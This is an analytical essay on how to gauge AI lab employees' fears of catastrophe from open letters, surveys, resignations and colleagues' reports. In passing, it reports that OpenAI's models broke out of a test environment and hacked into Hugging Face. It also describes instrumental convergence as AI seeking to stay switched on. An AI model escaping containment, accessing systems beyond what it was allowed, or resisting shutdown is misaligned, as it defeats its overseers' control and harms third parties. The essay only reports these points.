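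The signers counted for DeepMind gave their employer as Google, and some work well outside DeepMind, including one in the part of Google's cloud business that serves media companies. If LinkedIn's headcount covers only DeepMind, the share of DeepMind staff who had signed by that evening was probably below 1.9%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, so 199 signatures would be only about 0.1% of them.

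Trask's figures also end on the first evening. If signatures at Anthropic grew at the same rate as the total, its share would have reached about 11% by 2 August.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and at least five of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. If Marks is right that senior people at Anthropic are more concerned than others, the list overrepresents the most concerned part of the company.

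The statement was for current employees, so Kokotajlo and others who had left the industry in alarm could not sign. But several people who later made news signed on the first day. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, and Robinson signed too. So did Hubinger, Marks, Thomas and Wolfe, who all spoke publicly in September. Adding the autumn's warnings to July's signatures therefore counts these six people twice.

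About a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and under a fifth of OpenAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement and Google had not, so fear of the employer may explain the difference. But Meta had not endorsed it either, and its signers were about as willing to give their names as OpenAI's. Some people may also stay anonymous to avoid being contacted by strangers online.

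### Why a signature share is not a belief share

If 5% of a lab's employees sign a letter, it could be that half the staff agree with it and a tenth of those signed, or that only 5% agree and all of them signed.

Even a perfect count of supporters would not show how many people fear a catastrophe. Signers accepted that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to one of the outcomes people call catastrophic. But the statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction, so someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone who puts it at 60%.

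Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, called this "softpedaling". He objected especially to the opening sentence, which calls a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because the public would take it to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while signers could privately take it to mean machines replacing humanity. He would have preferred a sentence saying that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Still, he was glad the statement existed and called it progress.

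Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak and liked Soares's alternative, but said the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right. The organisers had said about as much as they could while still attracting so many prominent people, and employees could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

Mowshowitz was probably right about the tactics, but this makes it doubtful that the letter unmistakably showed, as he wrote, that many lab employees were "terrified of what might happen next". If people could sign without holding a particular view of the danger, their signatures cannot show that they were terrified. Some clearly were, as what they wrote beside their names shows.

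Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the AI race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on slowing it down together. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

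Others were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought the chance of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt seemed better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote elsewhere of being "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

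A few commenters worried mainly about something else. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety, and wanted binding regulation immediately. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines feared that a badly designed pause would put AI in the hands of a few people.

The comments are a better guide to belief than the signatures, but only 6% of signers left one. People with strong feelings are probably more likely to comment, as with employer reviews, so the typical signer may hold a milder view than the comments suggest. Some signers also wanted to influence others. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that everyone else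 wants to slow down. People with this motive might sign a statement weaker than their own view because they care more about getting many signatures than about stating exactly what they believe.

### Signing with the employer's approval

Few employees of Anthropic or OpenAI had reason to fear punishment for signing, because both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credited OpenAI's researchers with that help, which makes the company's own role less clear.

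Only 3.3% of OpenAI's employees had signed the statement by the first evening. If signing was safe and took a minute, that is some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone there was desperate for a slowdown, but it does not rule out widespread concern. Many employees may not have heard of the statement by then, and nearly 200 more people across the industry signed over the next five days. Others may have agreed with it but thought that petitioning the government was pointless.

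Employer approval can also attract signatures from people who don't care much. At Anthropic, an employee who saw the chief executive and several co-founders on the list might have signed out of loyalty. That could partly explain why Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, although they may also have been more worried about AI.

Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond to CNN, so signers at those companies had less reassurance. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its employees may have been unconcerned, or may not have wanted Musk to see their names.

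About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan described widespread alarm afterwards inside and outside the labs. The same statement might have attracted fewer signatures in June, even if people's long-term estimates of the risk were the same then.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

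"Pacing the Frontier" is much smaller than the letter OpenAI's staff wrote after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. About 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, or 90%, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. That letter is weaker evidence of what employees believed than the 90% figure suggests, even though a share that high seems to leave little room for selection.

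OpenAI employees had a great deal of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that a tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares to investors, had been under way. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) put the company's valuation at $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the private market for OpenAI shares dried up after Altman's dismissal, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of transactions pending.

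Current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff. Sohail summarised their accounts in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, and Microsoft had made only a verbal promise to match people's pay. One employee did not consider Altman the best chief executive but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake. Some felt pressured to sign. If these accounts are typical, many signers neither intended to carry out the letter's main threat nor agreed with everything else in it.

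Even Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that staff had increasingly pressured him to change sides. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, refused to sign. By his own account, he agreed that the board should resign but disliked that the letter did not demand an independent replacement. He too described pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him the following spring, officially for leaking information. He said the company had told him that his memo about its poor security was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

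Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* (2024) that if people later suffer for refusing to sign, nobody can tell how many signers meant what they signed. This concern is stronger when 90% of a company has signed, because colleagues and managers can easily work out who has not, than when 3% has signed, as at OpenAI in July 2026, and a missing name attracts no attention.

The people who did not sign in 2023 may therefore be more informative than those who did. Ten people at OpenAI had written a paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One had since left the company, and only five of the remaining nine signed. If each had independently had a 90% chance of signing, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or fewer would sign. This may mean that researchers close to safety work trusted Altman less, or felt less pressure to sign. But somebody picked out this paper after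 the signatures were available, and with enough papers to choose from, one is likely to look unusual by chance. The nine also probably didn't decide independently, since co-authors talk to each other.

None of these decisions shows how worried anyone was about extinction, because the letter was about who should run OpenAI. Someone who feared a catastrophe could have signed because moving the whole staff to Microsoft seemed even riskier.

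### The thirteen who asked for a right to warn

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", the letter explicitly mentions the loss of control of autonomous AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". The signers wanted AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and support open criticism. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

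Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Five still worked at one of the two companies, and the four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Those four were about 0.5% of OpenAI's 2023 staff, and probably a smaller share of its staff by June 2024. In 2026, OpenAI staff were at least six times as likely to sign "Pacing the Frontier" as they had been to sign the earlier letter, and more than four in five of those who signed gave their names.

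This does not show that worry at OpenAI had increased sixfold. Employees who signed in 2024 would have been accusing the company of silencing them, weeks after a public scandal about its exit agreements, while those who signed in 2026 were joining its chief scientist in a request to the government.

The views of individual signers also show that an employee's decision to sign depends heavily on what a letter requests. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He wanted employees at every lab to have the right to warn because he believed that AGI could pose an existential threat. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that public discussion of the risk was critically important but thought the letter was a serious mistake, because it would let safety staff disclose confidential information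 whenever they judged it necessary. He also said that people at the labs had been "talking about p(doom) nonstop" with their leaders' support. Two years later, Achiam and Nanda both signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The labs' ranking by number of signers also changes with a letter's subject. In February 2026, more than 160 Google employees and only about 40 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing some military and surveillance uses of AI. Five months later, OpenAI's signers clearly outnumbered Google's on "Pacing the Frontier".

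## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Surveys involve less guesswork than leaks and resignations because the surveyor chooses whom to ask and can count those who refuse. But outside surveyors don't have a staff list for any AI lab, so they usually draw their samples from people who have published papers, most of whom work at universities.

### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, 14% of the 182 invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at an AI lab, four had left one, nine were academics, three came from other technology companies and two came from non-profits. Lab researchers described regular discussion of self-improving AI, while academics described very little.

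Twenty of the 25 participants (80%) identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field and colleagues recruited people with an interest in the subject, so this share is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came from participants' recommendations and from contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues also looked for dissent by contacting critics of the idea and asking participants to name people who might disagree with them. This widened the range of views but didn't make the proportions representative. The 157 invitees who gave no interview may have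 been sceptical, bound by confidentiality or busy.

Participants also had different dangers in mind. In 18 interviews they said automated research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They raised the concentration of power in six interviews, and the loss of jobs or of human relevance also in six. The interviewers asked how worried participants were about automated research compared with other AI risks, not how likely a catastrophe was, so the 20 out of 25 figure does not measure anyone's p(doom).

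Some of the study's counts depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. Their summary says that 17 of the 25 participants expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for internal use. Their chart on a similar question, which has a middle category for nuanced answers and leaves out people with no clear view, shows that only 10 of 20 expected labs to keep such models internal. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort transcripts for the charts. One researcher developed the coding scheme alone, so the team could not check whether a second person would have applied it the same way.

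Current and former lab staff differed on one question, whether a clear path to automating AI research already exists. Most current staff thought so, while former staff were divided. Academics' views varied more widely, and several expected major obstacles. If people left labs mostly because they thought runaway progress was close, former staff should have been at least as sure of the path as current staff, but in these interviews they were less sure.

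With only four leavers and seven stayers, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose all seven stayers and two of the four leavers saw a clear path. If leaving had nothing to do with opinion, both doubters would still be among the leavers about 11% of the time. The stayers had also seen newer models, which could explain some of the difference. And an engineer may expect automation within two years and look forward to it, so expecting it is not the same as fearing it.

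Participants offered two explanations for why lab researchers were less sceptical than academics. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched AI improve for years while the arguments that it would stall "just turned out to be false". On this account, academics would become less sceptical if they saw what lab staff see. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, in which case the two groups would disagree even if they had seen the same evidence.

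Asking the same people before they joined a lab and again a year later would help separate these explanations. A standing panel could do this if enough of its members changed jobs, and its organisers could also keep questioning members who left a lab. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a panel, whose members make forecasts and give written reasons for them. The paper analyses 1.7 million words of those reasons.

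In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), later written for a wider audience, Field says that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own jobs than any others. This fairly summarizes what many participants told him, but as a claim about the companies' researchers in general, it is based on seven current and four former employees.

### Who is on the list

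Surveys of the wider field are much larger, but their results vary widely. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round had all published at major conferences or in major journals. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people whom a team at University College London had surveyed in mid-2024. A smaller survey, published in 2025, had 111 respondents. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who attended a February 2026 event about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

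| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023 | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers in an online archive | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
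| Survey of 111 experts | AI experts | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders* | People at an event on existential risk | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25%, mean of 34% |

The first and last surveys asked about much the same outcome, but the typical safety leader's estimate was five times the typical author's. AI's progress between the surveys may explain part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from who was surveyed, since people who think extinction is very unlikely seldom go to events about preventing it.

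The 59 were the respondents who had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Commenters complained that the guests came largely from one circle connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They said this left out other groups worried about extinction, such as people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaigners of Pause AI. Both groups are more pessimistic than most, so the survey may have missed some of the people most alarmed about AI. One of the people behind the survey agreed that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critics did.

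People can also answer differently when their names are attached. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk. To explain a gap between its results and other estimates, one commenter suggested that publishing estimates with names attached might favour lower ones, and that respondents might have been influenced by knowing that an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran the survey. If the first suggestion is right, lab employees who state a p(doom) publicly may give lower numbers than they would in an anonymous questionnaire.

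Nearly all of these lists include few lab employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. It had 272 participants, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company and 102 at a university. In a group like this, a reader could not tell from the overall result what the lab employees thought. Suppose half of everyone else thinks a catastrophe is likely. The overall figure is then 52% if all nine lab employees agree and 48% if none of them does.

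The University College London survey had a similar problem despite its size. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they collected 165,226 author names from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The rest worked in industry or government, and most companies that employ AI researchers don't build the most advanced models. The method also misses lab engineers who aren't named on any paper. O'Donovan and colleagues expect AI researchers to become harder to reach as more of the research moves to companies, which have reasons to be secretive.

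O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the lab researchers Field interviewed saw a clear path to automating their own work. The questions were different, but people who expect current methods to fall short probably worry less about those methods than people who expect them to succeed.

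### How the question changes the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded from the 3.4% figure that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and they called the finding a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that existential risk was not what most researchers thought of first in 2024. More of them named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%).

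But the question allowed only one main worry, so its result is compatible with that of the 2023 survey. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and is certain that it is already spreading misinformation, could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry and still have counted among the more worried half in the 2023 survey.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers divided the topics. They counted concerns about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, along with advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent whose answer they filed under safety warned that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these categories to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit for the five, because a single answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these answers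 were vague or mild. However, a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic would probably be counted under malicious use. Depending on the definition, between about one respondent in 30 and one in eight was most concerned about something like a catastrophe.

Critics have the opposite complaint about the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey belongs to a series run by an organisation concerned with existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how unsure people are. These criticisms are reasonable. Someone who had never considered the matter might write 5% because zero seems too confident. But open questions also bias answers, towards whatever was in the news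 that month, and they don't measure how likely respondents think any danger is.

The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) describes a 2023 survey by that institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. The survey asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI, and researchers who use probabilities at work may answer more consistently than other people. Still, an effect this large makes it hard to argue much about whether lab employees believe 5% or 10%.

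Summaries can also misrepresent experts' answers. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the underlying report argued that this misdescribed the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes more clearly defined questions. For example, experts expected annual cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Events will eventually show which forecasters were accurate on such questions. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored in the same way, because no one would be alive to score them if extinction occurred.

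A general question about optimism also fails to show how many researchers worry about serious risks. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and only 9% thought the risks were greater, but some of the 87% may still be worried. In the 2023 survey, 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. A lab employee who sounds cheerful about AI in an interview could easily belong to this group.

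The highest figures come from questions that ask respondents to agree with a statement, which is easier than naming a worry or a probability. In the survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers *should* be concerned about catastrophic risks. People with very different risk estimates could agree with that, just as they could sign "Pacing the Frontier". Even someone who thinks the risk is tiny because technical researchers are already dealing with it could agree.

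In the same survey, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to look for them. The first explanation would lead us to expect more worry among lab employees than among other researchers, since they hear these ideas at work, but we could infer little about the labs from the second.

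On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle thought this suggested that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The 2023 survey had already found plenty of unease beyond that group, but a majority for slowing down would be more of a change. "Slowing or stopping" covers both people who would like a few more months of testing and people who want an indefinite ban.

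How far that majority extends to the labs depends on who was invited to take the survey, how many of them replied, and how the lab employees among them answered. It is unclear from the older surveys how lab employees' views would differ. O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Field found that lab researchers took the most dramatic scenarios more seriously than academics did. Both findings can be true if the labs are unlike other technology companies, which they probably are.

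Researchers' views on how fast AI should be developed don't follow neatly from their views on risk either. In the London survey, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. This is evidence against assuming that lab staff who expect AGI also want to slow down.

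### The people who do not answer

Most people who receive these surveys do not respond. The 2023 Expert Survey had a response rate of 15%, which implies roughly 18,500 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which is the share who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, 4.3% were included in the analysis, and 3.7% answered the question about their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their respondents were not perfectly representative.

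As with company surveys, a low response rate distorts the result only if researchers' opinions affect whether they reply, and this could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who are very worried about AI may reply because they are glad to be asked. Those who think talk of extinction is silly may ignore the survey, or may answer it to register a protest.

The formula for the speaking ratio also works for surveys, with replying in place of speaking in public. Half of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If researchers who thought so were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share was a third. If they were half as likely, it was two-thirds. A ratio of two seems quite possible for a questionnaire about the future of AI, but a ratio of 75, like the one in the invented lab, does not, because answering a confidential questionnaire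 takes some time and carries almost no risk. This low risk is the main advantage surveys have over leaks and resignations.

Surveyors have tried to find out what nonrespondents think. The most direct attempt was part of a 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts about when machines would match human abilities and what risks would follow. The researchers randomly selected some of the people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did.

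Pressing a random sample of refusers to respond is the right approach because it seeks out the missing opinions, but three answers are far too few to show anything. Even if none of the three held some view, as many as 63% of refusers could plausibly hold it. Those three also eventually agreed to answer, and the people who still refused may have had the strongest objections to the survey.

The first Expert Survey, in 2016, used a larger but less direct check, comparing the demographics of 406 respondents with those of 399 people who had not responded. With groups of that size, the surveyors could expect to notice a difference of about seven percentage points or more in a trait that half of researchers share. Such a comparison can reveal, for example, that a survey has too many junior researchers or too many from one country, and surveyors can then give the underrepresented groups more weight.

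Comparing the demographics of respondents and non-respondents cannot show whether beliefs affected who replied. Two researchers of the same age, at the same university and with equally distinguished careers, may disagree completely about extinction, and only the worried one may have replied. Matching demographics would rule out this problem only if belief closely followed age, country or seniority. In the London survey, gender mattered for some worries (8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest concern), but most of the disagreement was within each group.

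Researchers who send reminders, as O'Donovan and colleagues did twice, can also compare early answers with late ones. But the studies of company surveys suggest that people who answer late may have little in common with people who refuse.

All these checks were made on surveys of the whole field, where a sceptic loses nothing by replying. Lab employees may also fear being identified, and some may think that any answer about unreleased models would breach confidentiality. So even if nonresponse caused little bias among conference authors, it could still bias a survey of OpenAI employees.

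### A random sample of lab employees

None of these surveys and interview studies used a random sample of lab employees. The closest is the group of seven current researchers whom Field and colleagues found through papers, workshops and contacts. They are good sources on how people at labs reason, but there are too few of them to show how common a view is. Even if they had been chosen at random and six of the seven were worried, the true share of worried employees could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

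Two earlier interview studies that Field and colleagues mention were even smaller, with eight and five participants. Both focused on how AI might speed up research and what might hold it back. Researchers studying the pace of AI progress have had more reason to interview lab staff than those studying the staff's fears.

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed surveying researchers at seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, as a step towards a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to walk out if enough of their colleagues made the same promise. The proposal assumes, based on earlier surveys, that researchers have safety concerns, but the large ones covered the whole field, not just lab researchers.

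A survey about support for a walkout would have trouble measuring what the typical employee believes. People who strongly oppose a walkout would have good reason to ignore the survey, and some who share the fears behind the walkout would not want their answers to link them to a list of potential strikers. The proposal also raises the possibility that Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to take part. The results might still be useful for judging whether a walkout had enough support to be worth organising.

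An outsider who only wanted to measure belief could sample employees from LinkedIn, but the sample would have the same errors as headcounts taken from the site. A lab could draw a much better sample because it knows exactly who works there. If a company with 5,000 employees picked 300 at random and all of them answered honestly, the result would probably be within six percentage points of the truth, a better estimate than all the resignations and leaks together can provide. The hard part would be getting honest answers. Employees would have to believe that nobody could trace their replies, so an outside organisation would probably have to collect them. Before seeing the results, the company would also have to commit to publishing them. Otherwise, the public might only see results from labs whose employees were not very worried.

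## What insiders report about colleagues and executives

Until a lab publishes a survey like that, outsiders can learn something about silent employees from their colleagues. One researcher may know roughly what fifty others think, so an informant report (an insider's statement about what colleagues believe) can cover people who never resign, leak or sign anything. Its value depends on which colleagues the informant knows and how openly those colleagues talk.

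### What they said about their colleagues

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted several informant reports within days. Axios, Nolan and Zeteo together quoted most of these posts. Leo Gao of OpenAI had made an earlier report in 2025, in a long comment on the blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*.

| Informant | Had worked at | Described | Reported that they |
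|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI staff | "have not deeply internalized" the stakes |
| Coxon | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic staff | understand the risks but are "locked in a race" |
| Marks | Anthropic | "AI developers" | believe AI could cause extinction, senior employees most of all |
| Hubinger | Anthropic | "we" | "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" |
| Anna Wang | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | "my peers" | commonly agree that the labs are racing irresponsibly |
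| Gao | OpenAI | OpenAI staff | mostly don't take extinction risk seriously |

None of them gave a percentage for their colleagues. Gao offered only a "guess" that the "vast majority" of people at OpenAI did not think of extinction risk from AGI as serious, and that "probably a majority" did not really take AGI seriously either. If "vast majority" means between 75% and 95%, then 5% to 25% of OpenAI's staff took the risk seriously.

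Coxon and Gao agree about OpenAI, though they wrote many months apart, one after leaving the company and the other while still working there. Their accounts are also consistent with the signatures on the July letter, which Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

Marks and Gao may have been describing different people, which could explain why they seem to contradict each other. Marks's phrase "AI developers" can mean the companies, their researchers or all their employees, while Gao described a whole company, including people who had recently arrived from Google and Amazon. Gao also wrote before the alarm over the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

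They also set different standards for belief. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can honestly say that AI *could* kill everyone, yet may never think about it at work. Gao would presumably say that person doesn't take the risk seriously. Many of the researchers who gave 5% or more in the 2023 survey may likewise have stopped thinking about the question soon after answering it.

Reporters can make these claims broader than the informants did. Hubinger wrote "we" without saying who that included. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) turned this into a statement about "the company's staff", a group that might include thousands of people Hubinger has never met.

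### Gao's explanation

Gao's comment is the most detailed of these reports because it also covers why OpenAI has so few worried people. Gao said that many people who fear extinction refuse to join the company. Those who join and care a lot often become very stressed, which Gao thought was a large part of why they leave. Most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Gao could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and considered even that case complicated.

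Gao said that people at OpenAI win promotions and resources by doing work that is obviously useful to the company, and that alignment research gets much more support if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who wants to study more distant dangers may conclude that they have no future there. If Gao is right, OpenAI can lose worried staff without any manager deciding to get rid of them, so counting dismissals will show very little about how it loses them.

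Another commenter found it "insane" that the heads of the labs kept warning of extinction while most of their own employees didn't believe them. Gao thought this was normal, and asked whether the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. Most people, in Gao's view, see their work as just a job and care more about their families, their pay and whether their colleagues are pleasant. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there, too fast for everyone to absorb the same outlook.

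A third commenter objected that OpenAI had not always been an ordinary company. Many early employees had strong views about the danger and then left, so in this commenter's view the indifference Gao described is partly a result of those departures. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a description of OpenAI's staff from 2022 or 2023 may not fit the current staff, because the company was much smaller then and many of its people were different.

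### Why informants might be wrong

Insiders know the colleagues they spend time with best. In 2024 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described constant talk of p(doom), while a year later Gao's colleagues there were apparently focused on other things. The company had changed in between, but the two men could also have given different accounts at the same time if they spent time with different teams.

Most of the September informants worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks both work on alignment. They may have been describing many of the same colleagues. If five people from one group each report that everyone they know is afraid, an outsider has five reports about the same group.

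Coxon could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but he had spent only four months at Anthropic and knew OpenAI's staff much better. One of his more concrete recollections, from his interview with WIRED, is that colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Other employees could confirm that they heard the phrase, though some who used it may have been more excited than frightened.

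People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, so a frightened researcher will usually overestimate how many colleagues are frightened. This makes the reports about OpenAI more credible, because Coxon and Gao are both very worried yet described colleagues who were not. It makes the reports about Anthropic less credible. When Drake Thomas offered to give up his equity, he added that he expected "a great many" colleagues across the industry would do the same, but he was guessing, and few of them have had to make that choice.

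The effect does not settle the matter, however. Gao said that people at OpenAI don't usually work through deep philosophical disagreements with their coworkers. If so, Gao may not know what many of them think, since someone who worries about AI can seem calm at work.

Informants usually have a case to make as well. Coxon wanted researchers to demand different conditions, and claiming that their colleagues were already afraid would encourage them to do so. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI equity, so his harsher description of OpenAI's staff was, if anything, against his financial interest.

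The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company, according to Fortune (2026). This criticism is fair to his accusations of irresponsibility, but it does less to weaken his claim about what people believe, since people rarely document fears they voice in private. Still, he didn't say which executives he had heard, or how many, and nobody can check the claim until he or the executives do.

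Nathan Lambert, a sceptic who knows the industry and writes the newsletter Interconnects, provides a better check. He considers complete extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He also supports openly released models, which governments could restrict out of fear of AI. Yet he wrote that many employees of the leading labs genuinely share Coxon's views. He was not sure they were a majority but called them "a substantial group". Lambert was describing the labs from outside, but he would probably prefer this not to be true, so his account is good evidence that more than a handful of employees are worried.

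### Asking about social circles

Pollsters can use what people know about their acquaintances without relying on whoever chooses to speak. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Mirta Galesic and colleagues compared asking people how they would vote with asking what share of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. Answers about contacts better predicted the results of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections.

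Asking people what those around them believe might work because each answer carries information about several people, including some who would never talk to a pollster. People who are embarrassed by their own opinion may also be willing to attribute it to their friends.

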